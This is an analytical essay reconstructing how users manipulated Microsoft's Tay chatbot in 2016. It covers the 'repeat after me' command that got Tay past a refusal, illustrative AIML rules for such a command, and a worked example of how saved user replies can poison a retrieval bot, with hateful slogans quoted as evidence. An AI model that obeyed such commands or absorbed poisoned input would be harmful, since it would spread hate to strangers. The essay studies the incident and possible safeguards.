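The two main chronologies seem to conflict on when Tay first came up on /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Exploring Possibility Space dates the first thread about Tay to 11:00 am on 23 March. Know Your Meme puts the post that introduced Tay to the board at around 2 pm "E.S.T.".

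The accounts probably differ because they use different time zones. The blog's author marked his own updates as Pacific Daylight Time, and 11:00 in the Pacific zone is 2 pm in the east. "E.S.T." strictly means Eastern Standard Time, but the United States had already moved its clocks forward that month, and Americans often use the abbreviation for whatever time it is in New York. If the blog's 11:00 is Pacific time and "E.S.T." here means New York time, the accounts agree, and the blog's other times also need three hours added to convert them to New York time.

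| Eastern time, 23 March | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8:14 am | Tay's first tweet | Know Your Meme |
| About 2 pm | First /pol/ thread on Tay | Know Your Meme; Exploring Possibility Space (11:00 Pacific) |
| About 7:50 pm | A Twitter user stumbles on the repeat command | Exploring Possibility Space (16:50 Pacific) |
| 7:55 pm | Instructions for the command appear on /pol/ | Exploring Possibility Space (16:55 Pacific) |
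| About midnight | Microsoft takes Tay offline | Know Your Meme |

Know Your Meme does not give a time zone for the first tweet, but an Eastern time fits the 16 hours that Tay was online. If so, Tay had been talking to the public for nearly six hours before /pol/ took an interest, and for more than eleven and a half hours before the instructions appeared there, which left about four hours before it went offline. If the blog's times were Eastern instead, the instructions would have circulated for about seven hours, and the blog's first thread would be three hours too early to match Know Your Meme's account.

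The thread that Know Your Meme describes drew 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots of conversations with Tay on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe. Users sent the bot the board's favourite themes, including Gamergate and the slogan "Hitler did nothing wrong". Exploring Possibility Space concludes from these threads that, in the first hours, people were trolling Tay "essentially at random", with no sign that they knew how it worked. It argues that they got plenty of laughs but did not corrupt the bot. Then somebody found the command on Twitter, and five minutes later another user posted instructions on /pol/, with an example showing that it worked.

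This is one blogger's reconstruction, and he may have missed earlier uses of the command, so 7:50 pm is the time by which at least one Twitter user had found it, not necessarily when it was first used.

People also posted about Tay on 8chan, a forum similar to 4chan with even looser rules. Cybereason quotes an anonymous user who reminded readers there, soon after the launch, that "it does learn things based on what you say". The user proposed starting with "basic history" and asked for help in "educating this poor e-youth". Neff and Nagy summarise a Fusion report by the technology writer Ethan Chiel, who found people on both forums sharing screenshots of private conversations with Tay and explaining how to make it repeat offensive statements.

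Some users did not need a forum to get involved. BuzzFeed News reports that people, including the user in its antisemitic example, joined in after noticing on Twitter what Tay could be made to do.

### An organised campaign or a copied trick

The 8chan post is the best evidence for Microsoft's claim that the attack was coordinated. Its author had a goal, believed that Tay learned from conversation, and invited others to take part. The instructions on /pol/ also support this claim, because they gave every reader the same method. Neff and Nagy refer to "a group of organized users" in their conclusion, and many of the people on these boards did share a purpose.

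The same record contains little sign of a plan. People on /pol/ spent hours trying things before anyone there posted the method, which someone had discovered by chance on Twitter. Nobody is known to have assigned tasks or agreed on a time. Cybereason's podcast describes the events as an attack and claims that a Microsoft investigation traced it to 4chan and 8chan, but even the podcast says the trolls had not planned to take control of Tay. It gives no source for the investigation, and none of Microsoft's three statements mentions either forum.

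Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, had objected to the word "coordinated" as soon as Microsoft used it. He accepted that some of the users might have worked together, but quoted a Twitter user's remark that "it doesn't take coordination" for people to send a chatbot such jokes. He argued that outsiders constantly mistake a subculture's spontaneous behaviour for an organised conspiracy. He found it odd that people who built an AI would make the same mistake, since their work depended on behaviour that nobody plans centrally.

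His explanation accounts well for the similarity of the messages. People who already share slogans and enemies will send a bot much the same things without consulting each other. When one person succeeds, the others can copy the attempt, and on Twitter the attempt and its result appeared side by side. It also didn't take many people to produce the offensive tweets. If each of the 315 replies in the /pol/ thread came from a different person, which is unlikely, and each person drew 20 tweets from Tay, that would make 6,300 tweets. This is under 7 percent of the bot's total output, but far more than the number of offensive tweets that became famous.

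Microsoft might have had better evidence than anyone outside. Its logs would have included private messages on Kik and GroupMe, and could have shown groups of accounts sending identical text in quick succession. Lee may have had such evidence in mind when he wrote of a "subset of people", but he published no such evidence, and he wrote only two days after the launch. The public record supports a weaker claim, that many people pursued a common target and some of them shared a method. "Coordinated" can loosely describe that, but it also suggests a degree of organisation for which there is no good evidence.

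Whether the attack was coordinated affects how unlucky Microsoft was. A company might reasonably fail to prepare for a planned operation by a determined group. But if a few bored people and a trick anyone could see were enough, almost any public chatbot would have been treated the same way sooner or later.

### Whether Microsoft should have expected it

Caroline Sinders (2016), a researcher who designed and tested software for building bots, made this criticism on 24 March in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design*. She argued that people naturally test the limits of a machine, much as video game players run into walls to see what breaks. They do this for fun and need not be especially malicious. A bot that people can teach to be racist has a design flaw, she wrote, "and that's on you". She considered it a serious oversight to assume that conversation on Twitter would be polite, given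 the site's long history of harassment, especially of women.

Sinders also thought Microsoft had anticipated some of the danger. It had prepared careful responses about Eric Garner, but apparently not about rape, domestic violence or Gamergate. She was judging from outside the company, but if she was right, Tay's near-identical replies about Gamergate were probably added late. Either way, Microsoft knew some subjects needed special handling and chose too few.

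Zoë Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, drew a similar conclusion. Quinn wrote that designers had failed if, in 2016, they did not ask "how could this be used to hurt someone", and attributed the insult to "content-neutral algorithms". On this view, the people who provoked Tay may be to blame for what they did, but designers knew such people existed and should have planned for them.

Published research supported the designers and gave Microsoft reason to expect abuse even if it knew nothing about 4chan. Neff and Nagy cite a 2001 study by Antonella De Angeli and colleagues, who found that people tended to dominate conversational programs, be rude to them and assume that they were stupid. They also cite a 2015 study that found people regularly used swear words and sexual language with chatbots.

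Companies also had practical warnings before Tay. In Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist*, the analyst Azeem Azhar placed Tay in a nearly twenty-year history of online pranks. His examples included "Boaty McBoatface", the joke name the public had just proposed for a British research ship. The closest precedent was a 2015 Coca-Cola campaign, which Ingram recalled in his article on Tay. Coca-Cola had set up a Twitter bot to repeat fans' messages, and the publisher Gawker Media got it to tweet passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Ftrain also said Microsoft should have remembered "the Coca-Cola Hitler moment".

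Lee answered that a company cannot predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes", and that it has to try such systems in public to improve them. He had a point, because a company can expect abuse without knowing which sentences will get past its safeguards. A list of banned words would not have solved the problem. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied "It was made up", which contains no offensive word.

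Microsoft could still have limited the damage without foreseeing the method. Azhar suggested having people check Tay's replies for the first few days, even if this slowed the bot down. A moderator who spent five seconds on each reply could check 12 a minute, so nine moderators at a time could have kept up with the 100 or so replies Tay sent each minute. The work would have been tedious, and some bad replies would have got through, but it was well within Microsoft's means.

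How serious the oversight was depends on the flaw, which Lee did not name. If it was the repeat command, Lee's defence is poor, because Coca-Cola had exposed almost the same weakness a year earlier, in an incident that also involved Hitler. If users had instead got their sentences into Tay's replies to strangers, the attack was more unusual and Microsoft's surprise is easier to understand. Even then, Microsoft's developers had reason to distrust text from the public. They filtered inappropriate content out of the conversations they stored for XiaoIce.

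## The view that users dictated the tweets

Davi Ottenheimer, who works in computer security, argued that users had dictated Tay's offensive tweets word for word and had taught it nothing. They had used a command that Microsoft had left open to anybody, he wrote in *Repeat After Me* (2016), posted on his blog flyingpenguin a few days after the launch. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science who wrote the blog Exploring Possibility Space, started from Ottenheimer's discovery and tried to work out where the command came from and what Tay did with the text. Thomas's account is more useful, partly because he publicly changed his mind about the most important point.

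### The exchange behind the screenshot

In Ottenheimer's account, a user writes "repeat after me", and Tay replies that it will do its best. The user sends an offensive sentence, and Tay posts it. The user then circulates a screenshot of only Tay's last post, so that people who see it take the sentence for Tay's own opinion. Ottenheimer compared this to taping your own voice and then presenting the tape recorder as a living companion.

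A screenshot of Tay's tweet could mislead even if it included the message just before it. Users sent the command and the sentence to be repeated in separate messages, so the screenshot would show the user's sentence and Tay's copy but not the command, and Tay would seem to be agreeing. Comparing the wording of the two messages is a simple check for copying. Tay's answer that the Holocaust "was made up" did not copy the user's question, so this kind of exchange did not produce it.

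A journalist can describe a tweet differently when the command that prompted it is left out. Business Insider's *Microsoft deletes racist, genocidal tweets from AI chatbot Tay* (2016) reported that Tay had "expressed agreement" with the Fourteen Words, a white-supremacist slogan. Neff and Nagy write that a user asked Tay to repeat the slogan and that Tay complied. If both accounts describe the same exchange, the user dictated the tweet that Business Insider reported as agreement.

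The clearest example of the command at work is an exchange reported in BuzzFeed News. Tay declined to make an antisemitic remark for a user, @pinchicagoo, and then posted it on command. This is close to a controlled experiment, since only the method changed. If conversation had by then turned Tay into an antisemite, the first attempt should have worked. But the refusal may have come from a rule Microsoft had written for sensitive subjects, which could also have kept Tay from using hateful sentences it had stored. The exchange therefore proves that the command got round Tay's defences, but not that Tay had stored nothing hateful.

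Ottenheimer blamed the false story on the people who took the screenshots. He wrote that they wanted credit for teaching a bot to say terrible things, and that news outlets believed them. He urged readers to demand the whole thread for every offensive tweet, and pointed out that users hadn't bothered to delete the messages in which they gave the command. This advice was practical while Tay's tweets were still online, but after Microsoft removed them, much of the remaining evidence was screenshots taken by the people with the most reason to crop out the commands.

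Ottenheimer called the command a "backdoor", a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal security. He compared it to a shop's payment terminal that still accepts test cards. The comparison is fair in that Microsoft had left a risky function open to the public. But a backdoor usually gives an intruder some control over the system, and this command controlled one tweet at a time. He also wrote that the command had allowed Tay's brain to be "preprogrammed". This is hard to reconcile with his main claim, because if the users' text left no trace after Tay posted it, they had not programmed anything.

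### Thomas's retraction

On 25 March Thomas wrote in Exploring Possibility Space that dictation had done lasting damage. He argued that the sentences Tay repeated had also entered its language system, where Tay could reuse them and mix them with other text, and that the more people talked to it in the same terms, the more it would use them. This was a more precise version of the popular story, because it used the repeat command to explain how the hateful text had got in.

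At 5:25 pm Pacific time he added a note saying he now thought the paragraph was wrong. He had looked for dictated text in Tay's later tweets and found none. As far as he could tell, Tay repeated a sentence only in response to the command, and people then spread the result by retweeting it or posting pictures of it. He left the original paragraph above the correction.

That evening he also considered Business Insider's statement that users had dictated some, but not all, of the offensive tweets. He suspected that the site had relied on pictures posted by trolls instead of checking the threads, and said he couldn't vouch for the "not all". Fifteen minutes later he reported finding a thread in Google's stored copy of the page that showed one tweet no user had dictated, the remark about Ricky Gervais and Hitler.

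Thomas's retraction deserves some weight, because he looked for evidence of his own theory and dropped the theory when he found none. But his search was limited. He describes it only as "some searching" and does not say how many tweets he read. Microsoft had been deleting the worst tweets since the previous morning, and a second tweet with the same slur would have been an obvious one to delete. He also could not see Tay's private messages to other people.

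Other chatbots suggest what he might have found. NDTV describes *Bot or Not?*, a game whose bot reused phrases it picked up from players. After a handful of people flooded it with racist messages, its developer, Anthony Garvan, typed "Hi!" and the bot answered with a racial slur. Thomas quoted a programmer whose chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after he activated it. The programmer read the logs and traced the bot's anti-Asian remarks to one particularly vitriolic person.

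If Tay had reused dictated sentences as freely as Garvan's bot did, some people who sent it a harmless greeting should have received a slogan about Hitler in return, and they would have had good reason to post a screenshot. Thomas found no such case, which is evidence against rapid, indiscriminate reuse. It is weaker evidence against selective reuse, in which Tay would have sent a stored sentence only to someone who raised a similar subject. Garvan's bot also took longer to turn racist than the 16 hours Tay was online.

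The claim continued to circulate after Thomas withdrew it. Years later, Cybereason's podcast Malicious Life stated that "Tay absorbed everything it repeated", but gave no example of Tay reusing a dictated sentence.

### The argument from timing

Thomas also noted that people on /pol/ had been baiting Tay for nearly six hours before instructions for the repeat command appeared there. If Tay readily picked up language from anyone who talked to it, that baiting should have been enough to corrupt it, but Thomas saw no sign that it had. He concluded that the command, not the abuse in general, was the main cause of the worst tweets.

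He first used this argument to support the claim he later dropped. In the original version, ordinary abuse failed to get into Tay's language system and dictation then succeeded, while in the corrected version both failed. The six hours fit both versions equally well, so they cannot show what happened to the dictated text once users had found the command.

They do count against the idea that Tay took only minutes to absorb whatever it read, but slower learning is harder to exclude. If, for example, the software added new conversations to its store every six hours, the afternoon's abuse would have begun to surface in the evening, just as people were discovering the command, and an outsider could easily have mistaken two causes for one. The number of people abusing Tay probably also grew during the day as word spread, so the command was not the only thing that had changed by the evening.

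Thomas judged all this from threads and screenshots, without a count. A better test would measure, hour by hour, the share of Tay's tweets that were offensive but not copied from a user's message. That share should have risen if Tay was learning from the abuse, but stayed roughly flat if users were only dictating, while the number of copies jumped after about 7:50 pm Eastern time. Even a rise would need checking against what people were asking, since a bot that gets more questions about Hitler will mention him more often.

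### A rule from an older chatbot

Thomas doubted that the command was a product of machine learning. He wrote that it was "just too imperative", because software designed for chatting does not also carry out orders well. This was reasonable in 2016, though today's chatbots do both. He guessed that a programmer had written the command as a rule. One of his readers remembered the same feature from late-1990s chatroom bots that ran on AIML, and suggested that it might have come from there.

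AIML is the format behind ALICE, a chatbot that won the annual Loebner Prize for the most human-like program in 2000, 2001 and 2004. ALICE's software was free, and *Anatomy of ALICE* says that more than 500 volunteers helped to develop it. According to Game Developer, other people used its rules to build a large family of bots. A Microsoft engineer could therefore have easily borrowed some of those rules.

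Each AIML rule joins a pattern, which the user's message has to match, to a template for the reply. A rule that repeats a sentence can be very short:

```
<category>
  <pattern>REPEAT THIS *</pattern>
  <template><star/></template>
</category>
```

The asterisk stands for any words, and the "star" tag puts those words into the reply. A user who types "repeat this pineapple ruins every pizza" gets back "pineapple ruins every pizza", and the rule does not store the sentence for use in replies to other people.

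The exchange Ottenheimer described took two messages, so it would have needed a pair of rules. They might have looked like this, though the wording is only an illustration and not Tay's code:

```
<category>
  <pattern>REPEAT AFTER ME</pattern>
  <template>I will do my best</template>
</category>

<category>
  <pattern>_</pattern>
  <that>I WILL DO MY BEST</that>
  <template><star/></template>
</category>
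```

The first rule makes the bot agree. The "that" line limits the second rule to messages sent right after the bot says "I will do my best", and the underscore matches whatever the user sends. ALICE's own files contained such rules. One by Ringate (2001) stores the user's next message as a name after the bot asks "What can I call you".

An underscore also takes precedence over ordinary words in AIML, so a bot with this pair of rules would copy an antisemitic sentence before it reached any rule against commenting on Jews. That would explain why Tay refused @pinchicagoo's first attempt and obeyed the second, but Microsoft could have arranged its filters in many other ways with the same result.

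Thomas set out his evidence for the AIML theory in Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016). He had found a set of rules on GitHub that somebody had adapted from the September 2001 version of ALICE. It contained one rule for "repeat after me" and another for "repeat this". He then tried both phrases on a public version of ALICE, which echoed the words he typed after "repeat this" but answered "repeat after me" with only an ellipsis.

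Thomas inferred that Tay used ALICE's rules or a similar AIML library, and that Microsoft had failed to remove the "repeat after me" rule. His own test makes that less likely, because ALICE recognised the phrase but did not repeat the user's words. In the version on GitHub, it told the user to have a conversation and "not play word games". If Microsoft had left that rule unchanged, Tay would have refused the request, so somebody must have rewritten the rule or written a new one. Thomas acknowledged that Tay's rules might have come from an altered version of ALICE, but he did not produce a version that behaved as Tay did.

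The shared phrase is also weak evidence, because "repeat after me" is what most English speakers would call such a function. Thomas asked the anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked on Tay whether it used ALICE and AIML. The only comment below his question has been deleted.

Ottenheimer claimed much more than these findings supported. He wrote that Thomas had "proved the analysis true" and called the result "scientific proof", but Thomas had found a plausible precursor to the command and had not seen any of Tay's code. The journalist Stilgherrian (2016), who discussed Tay on Australian radio, described Thomas's work more modestly as "more detailed research".

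Developers of older chatbots treated repeating and learning as separate functions, which is useful evidence even if Tay contained no AIML. Two of the free AIML files on Square Bear (2010), the website of Mitsuku developer Steve Worswick, add these functions to a bot, and a developer could install either without the other. With one, called Copyme, the bot copies everything the user types until the user has said "Stop copying me" twice. The other lets users teach the bot facts, so that after "Learn the sun is hot" it answers the question "What is the sun?" with "hot".

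ALICE's developers were wary of letting the public teach a bot. *History of Alice* warns that many users try to sabotage a bot with false information, and that a human editor would still have to sort through what they tell it. The fact that Tay repeated sentences on command is therefore no reason in itself to think it kept them.

### A forgotten tool or a deliberate game

Thomas thought the command was probably left over from early development, when only engineers talked to Tay. On this view, Microsoft failed at quality assurance, the work of finding and removing defects before software reaches the public. He suspected that Tay, as a research project, might have had no engineers assigned to that work.

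BuzzFeed News instead described the command as a game, one of Tay's "playful" functions. This is easy to believe. Worswick wrote his Copyme file because people kept asking his bot to repeat what they said, "for some strange reason". Tay's reply to the command also suggests a game. Ottenheimer gives it as "I will do my best (to copy and paste)", and if those were Tay's words, somebody had written a small joke for the user, which engineers testing a program would hardly have needed.

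The repeat command seems more likely to have been a deliberate game than a defect. The functions that Neff and Nagy list from Microsoft's page "Things to Do With Tay" do not include a repeating game, and a Twitter user seems to have found the command by accident, but designers sometimes leave a game for users to discover. If the game was deliberate, a tester looking for defects might have passed the command because it worked as intended. The mistake would then lie with whoever decided that a public account should post any sentence on request, which Walker called "a poorly conceived piece of programming".

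The command's purpose also affects how much Tay could have learned. Thomas suggested that engineers had used it to "manually seed" Tay's language system and see how it behaved afterwards. Seeding would require the system to store what the engineers typed, so if he was right, dictated sentences went into the same system where he had just failed to find them. At 8:19 pm he added that the command might date from before the full language system was working, which avoids this problem. There is also no problem if the command was a game, because the bot could discard each sentence as soon as it had posted it.

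### The same weakness in pictures

The trolls found another exploitable function, which put captions on faces in photographs. Thomas had suspected that Tay had other exploitable rules, but thought the trolls had not found them. According to Neff and Nagy, Microsoft advertised the captioning function by inviting people to send Tay selfies for "fun but honest comments". The BuzzFeed News reporter thought the result "pretty neat" when the face was Donald Trump's, but Tay captioned Hitler's in the same way.

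Tay could have done this without learning anything about Hitler. The software had to detect a face, an ability that developers train before release, but it did not have to recognise whose it was. The captions were probably stock lines, and Tay may have picked among them by a person's apparent age and sex, since it described Lili Cheng as the "cougar in the room". A compliment that is harmless on a teenager's selfie looks like praise of Nazism on a portrait of Hitler, and no list of banned words would have stopped it.

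This was not dictation, because Tay came up with the words to go with the user's picture. But it supports the broader argument that people could get Tay to post offensive things by giving its ordinary functions the wrong material, without changing how it would respond to the next person.

### What dictation leaves unexplained

Thomas acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code, test results or procedures. He called his claims "extrapolations from the evidence", drawn partly from his own experience in software development. He wrote that he might be wrong and hoped somebody would produce contrary evidence. He accepted that persistent trolling can corrupt a chatbot, but argued that the repeat command was the main cause of Tay's worst tweets.

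Ottenheimer went further, writing that the abuse "had nothing to do with learning" and that when he read Tay's threads, he almost always found dictation. He also cited The Verge as reaching the same conclusion. The passage he quoted attributes many of Tay's nastiest tweets to copying, but the article then says that some of the "weirder utterances" came unprompted. Its examples include the two contradictory remarks about Caitlyn Jenner, neither of which anyone had asked Tay to repeat. A week after the launch, Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* still maintained that "by no means all" of the racist tweets came from users asking Tay to repeat them.

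Anyone who thinks Tay learned nothing from its users has to find another source for these replies. Thomas attributed the Gervais remark to software drawing on a large body of text and making the wrong connections. If so, the material Microsoft collected before the launch is a likely source. He may be right, but he had no access to that material or to the code. The reply about the Holocaust is a more serious case of the same problem. Even if Microsoft had removed the repeat command before the launch, Tay might still have told a user that the Holocaust was made up.

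## The view that Tay learned from the abuse

According to the popular account, Tay told a user that the Holocaust was made up because other people had been sending it similar remarks all day. Alex Kantrowitz made this case most directly in BuzzFeed News, where he wrote that Tay's AI absorbed racist remarks as part of its learning process and eventually produced them unprompted. If he was right, removing the repeat command would not have prevented the damage, because ordinary conversation could have caused it more slowly.

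### Who believed it

Kantrowitz gave a technical reason in a radio interview, WRVO's *Internet Trolls Turn A Computer Into A Nazi*. He said software like Tay is supposed to learn "unsupervised", which he explained as learning without a programmer hovering over it. But researchers use the term to mean finding patterns in data that nobody has labelled, which a company can do months before a release. So even if the term was right for Tay, it doesn't show that the bot was learning on 23 March.

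Several people who worked on AI agreed with him. Roman Yampolskiy, head of a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville, told TechRepublic that Tay was designed to learn from its users and so would become "a reflection of their behavior". Louis Rosenberg, the founder of Unanimous AI, compared Tay to a parrot in a seedy bar that picks up bad words without knowing what they mean. The comparison illustrates reuse well, since the parrot would also repeat those words to customers who hadn't taught it anything.

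Yampolskiy's own precedent supports this view less well. He recalled that IBM's question-answering system Watson had started to swear after learning the Urban Dictionary, a website of slang. But according to NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay*, an IBM researcher had deliberately fed Watson the entire dictionary. Watson is therefore an example of staff choosing bad source material, which is a different explanation of Tay from abuse by users. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Wired that Tay was a case of "garbage in, garbage out", but he could have meant either what users sent or what Microsoft had collected.

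According to Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, Tay at first only repeated what trolls said to it but before long had "learned" to say such things without anyone goading it. Dated tweets could support this sequence if the dictated ones came early and undictated ones on the same themes came later, but Scherer summarizes the events rather than giving a timeline.

Dennis Mortensen gave the most specific account of the mechanism. He said the system continually added users' exact conversations to the text it drew on. He inferred this partly from XiaoIce, which did reuse its own conversations.

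Later writers mostly treated it as settled that Tay learned from the abuse. The abstract of Neff and Nagy's article describes Tay as "learning from interactions with Twitter users". Mauro (2017) wrote in *Chatbot Based Content Discovery* that the system learned directly from what users typed, without editorial control. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, a student's case study, explains that Tay used people's responses to refine its model and began to answer certain topics with hateful remarks it had learned from others. New America was more careful, attributing Tay's associations both to Microsoft's training material and to what Tay was exposed to afterwards, without trying to say how much each contributed.

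IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) reports that Tay "internalized" some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted, and cites Tay's reply about Ricky Gervais and Hitler as an example. The article does not identify a troll who had told Tay anything similar.

The number of people who held this view adds little evidence for it, because none of them is known to have seen Tay's code and several based it on the same few sentences of publicity.

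### What "smarter" promised

The most important of those sentences came from Kati London. She knew the design because she had led Tay's development, and she had no blame to shift because she spoke before anything went wrong. In his article on the failure, Kantrowitz quoted her as saying "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets", and added that this was now "undeniable".

He had cut London's sentence short. His launch article, BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Introduces Tay, an AI-Powered Chatbot*, quotes London as adding that Tay would get smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you", with more appropriate and relevant replies. The longer version is weaker evidence for the popular account, because it could also describe a bot that gets to know each user separately.

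London's remark could mean that everyone's conversations would improve Tay for everyone, if she used "you" to mean anybody, as in "the more you practise, the better you get". The context gives this reading some support. Kantrowitz reported London as saying that Tay's AI was designed to improve over time, and he thought some of the errors he had met might therefore go away. One of those errors was Tay's trouble with following group games, which storing his nickname and favourite food would not have fixed. But engineers could have fixed that problem, and the idea that the errors might go away was Kantrowitz's own inference.

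Other launch-day coverage leans the opposite way. The Next Web's *Microsoft just built a chatbot that talks like a teen, emoji included* (2016) said that Tay would get smarter by using people's personalised information. Vanian reported that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it and would "also" record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people, as if these were two separate abilities. Tay's website had linked them with "so", saying that the bot got smarter so that the experience could be more personal.

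Walker quoted London's sentence in full and concluded from it that Tay drew on racist remarks "when responding to other people". He may have been right about Tay, but London had not mentioned other people or timing, and engineers could have made the improvements over weeks. Her statement supports the popular account only if "smarter" means that one user's words affected replies to others on the same day.

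Personalisation alone could still have produced some of what the public saw, since anyone on Twitter could read the replies Tay had adapted to an abusive user. That would be a kind of learning from abuse, but a much narrower kind than Kantrowitz described.

In Ftrain's *Meet Tay*, the blogger asks the bot which database it uses, and it replies, "Talking with humans is my only way to learn". This is hardly evidence of how Tay learned, because Microsoft had said that Tay's main source was public data, and a comedian could have written the line for anyone who asked a technical question. When the blogger then asks whether the database is SQL Server, Tay answers, "it is pretty addicting?"

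Better support came from Microsoft several months later. Peter Lee had avoided saying in his apology that Tay learned from its attackers, but Microsoft's *O'Reilly Bot Day 2016* (2016), a web page about an October conference, describes Tay as a bot "whose learning capabilities were corrupted by trolls". Taken literally, this means Tay was learning while the trolls were talking to it. The page summarises a talk by Lili Cheng, who ran the lab where Tay was developed, so the wording may come from someone who knew how Tay worked.

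The phrase may also have come from a publicist. An unnamed writer used it in passing, after the press had been telling the story that way for more than six months, and did not say what the trolls corrupted. It still deserves more weight than an outsider's guess and makes the popular account harder to dismiss as an invention of journalists, but a description of the mechanism would have been much stronger evidence.

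### How a bot could turn hostile in an afternoon

Sixteen hours left little time to retrain a neural network, but a retrieval chatbot can change its behaviour without retraining, because its replies depend on the text it has stored as well as on the program that searches it. Similarly, adding an entry to a library catalogue lets the next reader find the book, although the search rules have not changed.

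The bot only has to save a new exchange and add it to the index, which can take less than a second in a system built for it. The next search on the subject can then find the new reply along with the old ones.

In an invented example, a bot has 100,000 stored exchanges. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and aren't estimates of anything in Tay. When a stranger asks "what do you think of pineapple on pizza?", the bot finds 20 stored replies to similar questions and picks one at random. All 20 are harmless, so the chance of a hostile reply is zero.

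One afternoon the bot makes small talk by asking many users the same question about pineapple on pizza. Thirty of them have agreed to be unpleasant, and each answers with a different insult to people who eat it. The word "scum" appears in 24 of the insults. Then a user who doesn't know about the agreement asks the bot for its opinion.

| What the bot does with the 30 hostile answers | Hostile replies found | All replies found | Chance of a hostile reply |
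|---|---|---|---|
| Does not save them | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| Saves them for next week's update | 0 | 20 | 0% that day |
| Saves them at once | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| Saves them at once, but a filter rejects any with "scum" | 6 | 26 | 23% |

In the third case the hostile answers make up only 0.03 percent of the store, but they account for more than half of the bot's replies to this question. They compete only with the 20 other replies on the subject, so the size of the rest of the store doesn't matter. Tay's developers may have started it with a very large body of public text, but this would have protected it against a few trolls only on subjects the text covered well.

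The damage would also be confined to the subject of the insults. A stranger who asked this bot about the weather would get a normal answer, because its search would not retrieve the insults. So the many friendly and silly tweets that Tay sent on 23 March do not refute the popular account, since a bot that had learned hateful replies about Jews could still have asked people for selfies.

It would not need much time either. Tay sent roughly 100 tweets a minute, most of them presumably replies, so 30 messages would have taken well under a minute.

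The way the bot ranks its replies can make it more or less likely to repeat an insult. Suppose all 30 users had sent exactly the same insult, and the 20 harmless replies had each occurred once. If the bot always picks the most frequent reply, it picks the insult every time, and would do so even if only two users had sent it. If the bot instead keeps only one copy of each reply, it chooses among 21, and the chance of the insult falls to about 5 percent. Developers might well favor frequent replies, since a reply that many people give is usually sensible, but this also favors a slogan that a crowd repeats.

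In the example, the filter stops 80 percent of the insults, but the stranger's chance of receiving one falls only from 60 to 23 percent. The filter would have to catch 29 of the 30 insults to get that chance below 5 percent. Ben Brown, who ran a company that made bots, wondered in a passage quoted by Ftrain why Microsoft had let Tay learn from "an unfiltered stream" of tweets. It is not clear that Microsoft did, since Tay had some filters for vulgarity, and such a filter could have been present and still let through any insult that avoided the listed words.

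The Harvard case study proposes two other safeguards. One is to have people approve users or conversations before the bot learns from them. This would return the stranger's chance to zero if the reviewers chose well, but the bot would learn more slowly. The other is to let the bot learn only from private messages, so that trolls get no public attention. That might discourage them, but it wouldn't change the calculation for those who persisted, because the bot would store 30 private insults just as it stores 30 public ones.

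The example depends on the difference between the first two rows and the third. In every row, users send the same abuse to the same program, and Microsoft could truthfully advertise the bot in the second row as getting smarter the more people talk to it.

### Two bots that did turn racist

Some other bots do learn from abuse. Exploring Possibility Space quotes an account from Hacker News, a discussion site for software developers, of a chatbot that a single vitriolic user turned "casually racist". The bot did not stick to a single topic, and it kept producing abuse "for a while until it learned some more words".

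Its programmer didn't wipe its memory because he wanted to see whether the racism would fade on its own. After a few months the bot was much less racist but still occasionally said something offensive. The invented pizza bot would behave the same way. If users gave it 250 more harmless answers, the 30 insults would be among 300 replies, and the stranger's chance of getting one would fall from 60 percent to 10. More harmless answers would lower the chance further, but it would never reach zero unless somebody removed the insults.

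One person was enough to spoil that bot, presumably because it had received few messages from anyone else. The number of messages matters more here than the number of hours. Spoiling the bot took at least a day, which is longer than Tay was online, but Tay received messages much faster. If a hobbyist's bot handles 500 messages a day, which is a guess, two days of its traffic would equal ten minutes of Tay's. At Tay's rate, a bot that saved new replies immediately could have handled months' worth of the small bot's messages before Microsoft's staff went home for the evening.

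The other example is Anthony Garvan's *Bot or Not?*, the game whose bot greeted him with a slur. NDTV reports that some players had worked out that the bot would eventually reuse phrases it learned from humans. Garvan at least partly fixed the problem by removing the slurs and making the game mildly troll anyone who tried to put them back.

He believed that Tay had gone wrong for the same reason as his own bot. He had more practical experience of this failure than most people who commented on Tay, but he was arguing by analogy. He knew that his bot saved players' phrases and gave them to other players, because he had written it to do so. The Hacker News story is plausible, but it is an anonymous comment that nobody can check. The two cases show that a bot designed to reuse what people say can turn racist quickly and with few people involved, but not that Microsoft had designed Tay that way.

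### The missing trace

Both of those developers could work out where their bots had got the offensive language. Nobody has published a similar finding that traces something Tay said to one user back to another user.

*AI & Trust*, a teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, comes closest to showing that Tay reused what users told it. It puts a user's message about the September 11 attacks next to a similar tweet by Tay, but does not state who received the tweet or what prompted it. Tay could have been answering the same user or obeying a repeat command, and the similarity would not be a sign of reuse in either case.

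This absence is some evidence against the view, because many people could have noticed a trace. More than 50,000 accounts followed Tay, according to TechRepublic. The people on 8chan who set out to educate it would have had every reason to show off a success, and the most impressive one would have been Tay repeating their slogan to an innocent stranger. Russell Thomas, who at first believed in this kind of learning, looked for examples and gave up the idea when he found none.

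Defenders of the popular account can answer that the evidence has disappeared. Tracing a phrase requires both the message that taught it to Tay and the later reply that used it, and these would usually be in different threads. Microsoft deleted many of Tay's worst tweets, which removed some of these replies. Many of the messages that taught Tay the phrases may have been private ones on Kik, GroupMe or Twitter that only the sender and Microsoft could see.

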